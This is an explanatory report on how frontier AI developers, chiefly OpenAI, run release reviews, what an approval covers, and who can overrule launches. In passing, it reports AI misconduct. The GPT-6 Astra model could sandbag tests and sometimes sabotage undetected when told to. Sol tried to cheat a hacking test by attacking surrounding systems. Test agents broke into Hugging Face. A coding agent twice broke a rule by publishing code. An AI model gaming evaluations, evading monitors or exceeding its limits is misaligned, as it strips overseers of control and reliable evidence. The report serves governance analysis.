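# Release Review of Frontier AI Models: Who Approves a Feature, and Whether the Approval Holds Under Fine-Tuning and Partner Deployment

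## What a release review is, and what exactly it approves

In a release review, an AI developer examines its own model or a new feature before deciding whether to release it to customers. Staff test what the model can do, describe the protections around it and estimate what could still go wrong. Someone with the authority to decide then releases the product, restricts it or holds it back. A safety gate is a point in this process that a product cannot pass until it meets safety conditions the developer set in advance.

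Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT. A developer trains one by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the system can write, program and answer questions. Nobody can list everything people will do with such a model, so a reviewer has to judge it together with the protections and limits around it. The review's worth depends on who decides, what the decision covers, and what stops someone from releasing a model without approval.

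### From the end of training to public use

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published several accounts of the weeks before the launch, which makes Astra a convenient example.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal evaluations it could no longer rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. Critical is one of two capability thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires extra safeguards. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them while it is still in development.

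By 1 September the testers had firmer evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the testers built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate exercise under expert supervision, it escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

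Safeguards are the measures that reduce risk in use: trained refusals, content filters, monitoring and limits on access. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, and tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, against 59% for Sol. About one in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and the filters and account monitoring have to catch those. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are applied. It never reaches zero, so reviewers have to judge whether it is small enough.

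For that judgement, OpenAI's staff prepare two documents. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguard against each. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk, and the known weaknesses of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI staff, reads both documents and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower launch. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

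Those intermediate outcomes matter because much of a review consists of setting terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment decision as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. It also stresses that a developer should reassess the risk after adding a safeguard and, if the risk is still too high, add more safeguards, stop the launch or recall a model already on the market.

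Under Astra's terms, the rollout was staged. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first give its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. Customers in Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, were to get those abilities next. A launch of this kind comes with a system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

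Monitoring continues after launch. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it checks all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Automatic filters called classifiers scan the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Developers' staff often use the strongest models before the public does. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about how they decide on public releases. One of OpenAI's gates for Astra was an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model stays within its instructions and limits) that the model had to pass before employees could use it.

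### A model, a feature, a group of users, a sales channel

When someone in a company reports that "safety approved it", the word "it" can stand for any of four things.

A release review can approve the model itself, meaning a particular version of the weights with whatever refusals the developer has trained into it. It can also approve a feature or product built on the model. In a 2023 paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described separate reviews for the two. It examined new OpenAI models together with OpenAI, through a joint Deployment Safety Board, and then ran its own review of each model "as deployed in a product". Its example was Bing Chat, a search assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both companies probed the model for weaknesses, and then a Microsoft team probed the application. Microsoft then added protections to the product: links to source websites, filters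 on the output, standing instructions to the model, and a cap on the number of exchanges in one conversation, because long conversations tended to drift. A different developer's product built on GPT-4 would have had the same model without that cap.

The ability to act probably changes a model's risks more than any other feature. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps through tools such as email, a browser or code. A person can ignore a chat model's wrong answer, but an agent may send a mistaken email before anyone notices the error.

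An approval can also be specific to a set of users. Earlier in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Will Arm Critical Cyber Defenders With Frontier Model*, OpenAI was offering one version of a model widely, with strong safeguards, and a more permissive version to security professionals in its Trusted Access programme. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter limit to accounts that it rates as higher risk, so two people can type the same request into the same product and get different treatment.

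The last of the four is the sales channel. Customers can use Astra through OpenAI's own applications, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, or through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. OpenAI explained that when the monitor intervenes in ChatGPT or Codex, a person may get the chance to review the paused action and let it continue, while through the API the task stops. The detector is similar in both cases, but the safeguard as a whole depends on whether a person is there to review the action.

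Partner deployment, in which another company or a government offers a developer's model in its own product or cloud, adds more channels. The host can change the model's protections. For example, Microsoft turned on its own content-safety filter by default when it offered Meta's Llama 2 on its platform. A host can also run a model with fewer filters than the developer assumed.

### The approved configuration

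The approved configuration is the combination of model version, safeguards, tools, users and sales channel that a review examined. The approval covers only that combination, because the reviewers' central finding, that the residual risk is acceptable, depends on every part of it. A very capable model with strict filters, available only to forty vetted experts, may carry less risk than a weaker one that anybody can use without filters. If someone removes the filters or gives more people access, the original risk estimate no longer applies.

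Similarly, a regulator licenses a drug for a particular condition, dose and group of patients. A tablet that helps most adults with high blood pressure can harm an unborn child. The chemical is the same in both cases, but the regulator judged it safe for other patients. In many countries a doctor may still prescribe the drug outside its licence, but the licence is then no evidence that the use is safe.

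The comparison fails in two respects, and both make the AI case harder. A drug regulator is separate from the drug company, while an AI developer reviews its own releases. A tablet also keeps its composition after it leaves the factory, whereas a customer may be able to change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on its old claims letters so that the model writes in the company's style. Anyone other than the original developer who changes a model and then offers or uses it is called a downstream modifier. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the safety training on which the approval relied, so the version in use may differ from the reviewed one even if the name and seller are the same.

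OpenAI's test reports show how much a result depends on the configuration tested. The company notes that Astra's scores on the newer browser flaws reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Another test simulated a hacking exercise in which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran that test without the usual cyber safeguards and cautioned that the figures do not describe normal use. Such tests help show what a model might do if a safeguard failed, but a number from one configuration can be too high or too low for another.

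The company's written policies follow the same logic. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to reviewing an existing model again when it significantly changes the conditions of the model's release, for example by enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features. The commitment applies only if the change means that the existing reports are no longer "reasonably applicable", and the SAG decides doubtful cases. OpenAI therefore judges for itself whether a change it wants to ship falls outside the approved configuration. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, also requires staff to write down why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. This is useful because a later reader can check those conditions against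 what the company has since changed.

Some researchers and developers want to go further and require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to deploy in a specific setting. Engineers in other industries have long used safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method transfers easily to frontier AI because it suits mature technology with well-understood hazards. Where hazards are numerous and hard to model, a well-constructed argument may create confidence that the evidence does not support. The same concern applies to any written approval of a frontier model. A precise description of the approved configuration makes it possible to notice a change, but it does not reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

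An approval also covers only certain harms. The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold and includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model could satisfy both and still give bad medical advice or expose a customer's files. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies, so a customer would need to know more than whether a model was approved under either framework.

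### Three kinds of gate

A decision to hold a model back has an effect only if something enforces it, such as software, a contract or a rule that staff are supposed to follow.

A software gate blocks an action unless set conditions are met. For example, a release system might refuse to publish any model version without a recorded approval. OpenAI describes a gate of this type around the weights of unreleased models, using encryption, detailed logs and multi-party approval so that no employee should be able to access them alone. The alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before internal use may be another. OpenAI calls it "blocking", but its safety overview does not specify whether code or a manager enforces it, and a manager in a hurry can make an exception more easily than code can.

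Gates also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose the pass mark, someone can usually override the result, and a gate that depends on detection fails when the detector misses something. OpenAI found that when testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected too. Astra kept to its limits better than its predecessor in ordinary testing, so these results show what the monitors can miss more than what the model tends to do.

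Contracts can bind people the developer does not employ. The terms of sale may forbid certain uses or require a partner to keep a filter on. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described teams that write its usage policies, monitor how customers use its models and take enforcement action where necessary. These measures do not physically prevent a breach. The developer has to notice one before it can respond, and by then the product may have been in use for weeks. Breaches are harder to notice when the model runs in a partner's cloud and the partner keeps the records.

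The remaining kind of gate depends on people following the policy, as much of the *Preparedness Framework* does. The SAG recommends, leadership decides, the company documents the reasoning, and any employee who suspects a violation can report it for investigation. The main text mentions no technical lock to stop a launch that lacks a SAG recommendation. If a manager launched without one, the framework would depend on a colleague knowing that a review was due and being willing to speak up.

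Safety engineers have long had reason to prefer locks to instructions. Ziosi and colleagues recount that hazardous industries usually rank safe design first among protective measures, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The ranking concerns products, but it applies reasonably well to the process of releasing them.

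A promise that rests on people is easier to believe when someone outside the company can punish a false account of it, as a recent case shows. At the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece in the software newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that outsiders could not verify the training delay because both the old date and the new one came from Anthropic alone. It made a similar objection to the 14-day wait, since Anthropic itself would decide which research was suspended and which was exempt as safety work. It compared the wait to the written rules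 its writer gives his coding agents, one of which had twice broken a rule in capital letters by publishing code. The piece offers no evidence that Anthropic broke its word, and it concedes that the training delay was probably real, since the company had already disclosed it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

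## What triggers a review and what evidence goes into it

Developers change their products too often to examine every change in full, so each developer writes its own rules, called triggers, to decide which launches get a full review. If no trigger applies, nobody has to prepare a report, and the people who would have judged the risk may never hear about the launch.

### OpenAI's triggers

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI applies a general test. A new or updated deployment needs a review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

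- a frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- an agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier
- a significant change in the conditions under which it offers an existing model
- a small update, or a distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger model), whose abilities turn out to have risen unexpectedly

The general test has two parts, and many launches pass because of the second. Once OpenAI has a sound Safeguards Report on hacking, it can release a later model with similar abilities under the same report. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. Reusing reports saves a lot of work, but reviewers often end up relying on evidence gathered for an earlier product.

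The test also covers only three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) mentioned the change in its headline. Manipulation returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, but OpenAI argues in that document that monitoring after launch may deal with it better than testing before launch. A model that had become much more persuasive but had not otherwise changed would probably not trigger a full review under either document.

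The *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own triggers, which apply to models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's abilities or a serious incident has occurred. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a better model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

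### Whether enabling fine-tuning still counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features" as examples of changed deployment conditions. These examples still stand, as the company does not appear to have published a new version by late November 2026.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no date. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices.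 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, does not replace the framework, but it describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to public release.

The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September under the old text, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that it did so in its August post, which set out stricter isolation for its training systems and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. But the framework contains detailed guidance only for the High level, so outsiders have no published Critical standard to compare Astra's safeguards with.

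### From numbers to judgement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all once used numerical triggers. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training efficiency. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment at a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

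The later versions leave more to judgement. Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3 in February 2026 and built it around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must discuss how the new model changes the analysis. Google DeepMind's version 3, from September 2025, provides for regular tests of its strongest models to detect when one is approaching a "critical capability level". If a model reaches such a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally.

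In 2025, OpenAI gave a good reason for the change: advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, so a rule based on compute would miss some of them. But staff can disagree in good faith about whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and an outsider can't easily prove them wrong. A regular schedule like Anthropic's helps a little, because a report is due even when nobody thinks a particular launch was important.

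### The dispute over GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model aimed at software developers, on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. Critics replied that the model's improvements were a reason to publish a safety report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. A month later Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision by saying that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

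OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, with a system card it described as the first under version 2 of its framework. The framework names o3 as an example of a frontier model but never defines the term. Heidecke's argument is reasonable for severe harms, since a weaker model is unlikely to create a danger that tests of a stronger one missed. It is less convincing for the other things a system card usually covers, such as resistance to jailbreaks, which depends on each model's own safety training and can be lower in a less intelligent model.

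Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety if rivals release 'high-risk' models* reported a former employee's allegation that OpenAI had dropped required safety tests of fine-tuned models without listing this among its changes. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework called for its staff to fine-tune a copy of the model for a particular misuse and see how dangerous it became, while the 2025 version has them test a copy that almost never refuses. The 2025 version suggests fine-tuning as a test method in only one example, where OpenAI plans to release the model's weights.

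The criticism is largely right, although OpenAI kept part of the old test. Testing a copy that never refuses shows what the model already knows, but not what it could learn from a few thousand well-chosen examples, which a customer with fine-tuning access might be able to supply. OpenAI does ask testers to match their methods to the access it expects users to have. A generous reading of this would require a fine-tuning test before OpenAI opens fine-tuning to customers, but the framework does not explicitly require one.

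### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. These reviews mostly cover how new features affect privacy, young users and harmful content, and are separate from frontier model tests. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before a product team could ship it. Under the new system, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of conditions to meet before launch.

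Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for novel and complex issues. But internal documents that NPR had seen suggested Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees worried that product teams, whom Meta judges mainly on how fast they ship, would now assess the risks of their own products.

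The plan went ahead at least in part. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automated checks had taken over much of the routine work.

Automation can improve a review by applying rules consistently and giving experts more time for difficult cases. Its weak point is the questionnaire, because a team that does not realise its feature is unusual will describe it in ordinary terms, and the software will then treat it as low-risk. A human reviewer might have asked a follow-up question. Estimating how often this happens at Meta requires knowing how many automated approvals people later recheck, and what they find.

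### The evidence file

Once a trigger applies, OpenAI's staff begin with the Capabilities Report. Most of it comes from automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. For biological weapons, experts wrote questions about five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Testers use the model's most powerful settings and a version that rarely refuses, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

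A high score shows that a model can do the test task, which is usually easier than the real-world task it represents. OpenAI therefore notes that passing some of these tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold.

Low scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Yet the Safety Advisory Group may conclude from low scores that a model is below the High level. A lower bound alone cannot support that conclusion, which also requires that the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would and that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Astra could underperform undetected when told to. In doubtful cases OpenAI may assume the worst, as it did with Astra in early August.

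The advisory group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but a failed one tells reviewers much less, because someone with more time or different skills might have succeeded. OpenAI therefore suggests recording how much effort each success took. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* relayed reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, which would make a review that found no problems less reassuring. OpenAI argued that it needed automated tests to keep up with its more frequent model releases, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests.

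The Safeguards Report instead assesses whether someone could cause harm with the model as OpenAI intends to offer it. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model withholds its help even under pressure, that the monitors catch abuse in time, that the people with access are trustworthy, or some combination of these. Each argument needs its own test. To test the monitors, for example, a red team can send harmful requests and count how many get through. To test the limits on access, it can try to open false accounts and count how many it manages to open.

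Before 2025, OpenAI measured safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with its safeguards on. It now calls that approach flawed, presumably because a model that refuses a test question gets a low score even if a simple jailbreak would produce the answer.

A monitor may catch nearly everything in a safeguard test and still miss an attack in a part of the company where nobody has switched it on. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring of internal work had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest activity and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. The replacement system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing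 power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI's staff are supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the company's Preparedness Framework contains no figures. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection still applies, because the framework gives no threshold for judging whether Astra's refusal of 91.5% of jailbreak requests is a comfortable pass or a narrow failure.

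In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assembled this evidence for the most severe risks, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that relays the Financial Times. Other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks. Specialists may well test better when they work alongside the engineers who build the safeguards. But no team now works only on the worst cases, and a risk that falls between two teams is easier to overlook.

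### Four changes to an approved model

Suppose OpenAI has approved a chat model for ChatGPT. The model answers in text, has no tools, and scored below the High threshold in every category. OpenAI then makes one change at a time, always starting from the approved version.

First, it releases a minor update that makes the answers shorter. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't cover this update unless the model's abilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. That is sensible for most updates, but someone has to run a test to discover an unexpected rise, and the framework doesn't require one when nobody suspects a rise. The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap. In it, OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't promise to.

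Next, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model. This is the clearest of the four cases because OpenAI's framework mentions it by name. The framework requires a review when OpenAI opens the fine-tuning service, unless the original reports already took fine-tuning into account. It doesn't require another each time a customer trains a new version. A footnote discusses fine-tuned models, but only those that OpenAI makes itself, and it exempts most of them from further measures if the original model was below the High level.

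The third change lets the model read users' email and send replies. This might trigger a review, because email access could count as a significant new feature and the model might now count as an agent. But OpenAI decides whether the feature is significant and whether the agent substantially advances the frontier. A leaked inbox is also far below the framework's definition of severe harm. The case for a review would be stronger if the model had reached the High level, because OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe if it cannot act on the outside world, and email access would let it do so.

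On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI thought the change worth documenting, but adding an appendix doesn't require a new Capabilities or Safeguards Report. OpenAI also described dots as building on existing abilities, and reasoning of that kind would allow it to keep using the old reports.

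Finally, a telephone company in one country offers the original chat model to its subscribers. No written trigger specifically covers this. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't mention partners or countries, and the nearest trigger in the *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's own systems. If the partner switched off a filter, the general rule about changed deployment conditions could apply, but only if someone told OpenAI. The launch might also bring in many users who write in a language the red team barely tested. OpenAI again has to judge whether that is a significant change, and a launch team that sees the same model with the same filters may not think to raise the question.

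Real products often combine these changes. The telephone company might fine-tune the model on its customer-service records and then connect it to subscribers' email. If OpenAI's staff compare each new version only with the one before, every step can look too small for a review. The framework suggests a better test, which is whether the original reports still reasonably apply. The finished product would need a review under that test, because the reports described the chat model before the company fine-tuned it and enabled it to send email.

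## Who decides, and who can overrule the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can advise against a release but cannot stop it, because leadership makes the decision. A committee outside management can overrule leadership, and an agreement with California's Attorney General has backed that power since October 2025.

### The chain of decision at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* defines leadership as OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. A member who thinks a model is unsafe can object, but the objection is not binding.

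It can still matter if it leaves a record that someone more senior will read. The framework does not name the group's members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out in April 2025, so outsiders have little basis for judging how independent the group is.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above leadership. OpenAI created it in May 2024 as another advisory body, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members, so he would have helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until the company addressed the committee's concerns.

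OpenAI's more recent documents describe the chain loosely. *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted in November 2026, says that OpenAI's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bases OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk on the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The framework never names the person who approves a deployment and refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework*. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees the most serious risks there, but the framework does not specify whether it can block a launch.

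This wording may simply leave room for minor decisions that don't need a committee. It would also let leadership go ahead without asking for advice it expected to dislike.

### The California memorandum

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, so OpenAI needed him not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which he agreed, and several of them concern the SSC:

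- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract with the company gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require further safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy.
- Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as the directors.
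- The nonprofit must warn the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The second of these terms makes the *Preparedness Framework* a minimum requirement. If the SSC has concerns about a model, leadership cannot resolve them just by showing that the model scored below the High threshold.

Under another term of the deal, when the company's directors address safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

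The memorandum describes the committee's power both as a right to approve launches and as a power to halt them, which could work quite differently. With an approval right, a launch waits until the committee agrees, whereas with a power to halt, it goes ahead unless the committee acts, so a committee that hears about a model too late can't stop its launch. The contract between the nonprofit and the company may specify which power the committee has. OpenAI had to give the contract to the Attorney General but has not published it.

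The best public evidence is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data "prior to final review" had delayed a model. This suggests that the committee normally reviews models before release. He also said that nobody had pushed back, which is a good sign but means nobody knows what would happen if Altman refused.

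If OpenAI broke the agreement, the Attorney General could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The Attorney General does not approve individual releases, so he would probably have to learn of a breach from the regular meetings that the memorandum requires, the press, or someone inside the company.

### Who sits on the committee

The chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board. Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since September 2024. The other members then were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

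Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would keep his government role but recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify, and not to treat his joining as an endorsement.

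His appointment also met a deadline in the California memorandum, which required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter who served only on its own board. Delaware's Attorney General set a similar condition, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, counts eleven directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to control. Those nine can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any question that comes before the full nonprofit board. The California memorandum requires notice of changes to the SSC's authority, but it has no similar rule about replacing the committee's members. A majority that disliked the committee's decisions might therefore find it easier to replace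 its members than to change its powers.

Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the directors to put the mission before the company.

### The critics' verdict after a year

Not For Private Gain assessed each of the restructuring terms in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It rated the company "presumed compliant" on the approval right because outsiders cannot see the contract, and "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that directors consider only the mission.

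The main evidence for the last rating was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. These facts show poor control over testing, but not that anyone put profit before safety, since people who care only about the mission can also misjudge a warning.

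The coalition's complaint about resources is stronger. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The coalition also could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments. When a lawyer at the trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Taylor is right that a supervisor doesn't need to run its own laboratory, but part-time directors without staff have to rely on the company to tell them which risks to examine.

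The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It criticizes Christiano's arrival as last-minute, which seems harsh given that he joined about six weeks before the deadline. More seriously, it reports that Altman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. The mission-only rule covers decisions on safety and security, so it might not apply to a chip contract. However, a director with a stake in a supplier has a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing, and delaying a launch can slow that growth.

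OpenAI does not appear to have answered either assessment point by point, but it has contested one of the facts behind the report card's safety grade. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team*, on the news site The Next Web, that the company denies the Financial Times' account that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July and insists that the team remains. On oversight more generally, the Foundation argues that Christiano's appointment strengthens its governance by adding someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

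OpenAI could quickly settle some of the argument by publishing the contract and a list of each time the committee used its powers. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain asked for both in the first report.

### How other developers arrange the decision

Other large developers also state grand purposes, but these statements differ in legal weight. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes promises to benefit humanity from three of them. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI's is in its charter, a statement of principles, and Google DeepMind's is on the "About" page of its website. A court can hold directors to a certificate of incorporation much more easily than to a web page.

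The decision to release a model depends on more specific documents. The table below compares the safety frameworks that five companies published in 2025. Anthropic's row describes version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Each company's current rules are in the latest edition of its framework.

| Company | Who reviews | Who decides | Board's role | Appeal route | Published rule |
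|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff write reports for the Responsible Scaling Officer, with expert comments | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Sees a decision to proceed before it takes effect; approves policy changes | Anonymous reports of breaches to the Officer, or to the board if they concern the Officer | A model past a capability threshold needs the required safeguards |
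| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case for a corporate governance body | The "appropriate" governance body | None stated | None stated | General release only if the safety case is adequate for every critical level reached |
| Microsoft | Staff send executives an assessment and a recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | General corporate oversight | Anonymous reports through the company's usual channels | Risk is suitably reduced and the benefits outweigh what remains |
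| Amazon | The evaluation team reports to senior technical, security and legal staff | Senior leadership | None stated | None stated | No release above a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards |
| Meta | Product or research teams, with reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | None stated | None stated | No release of a high-risk model until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |

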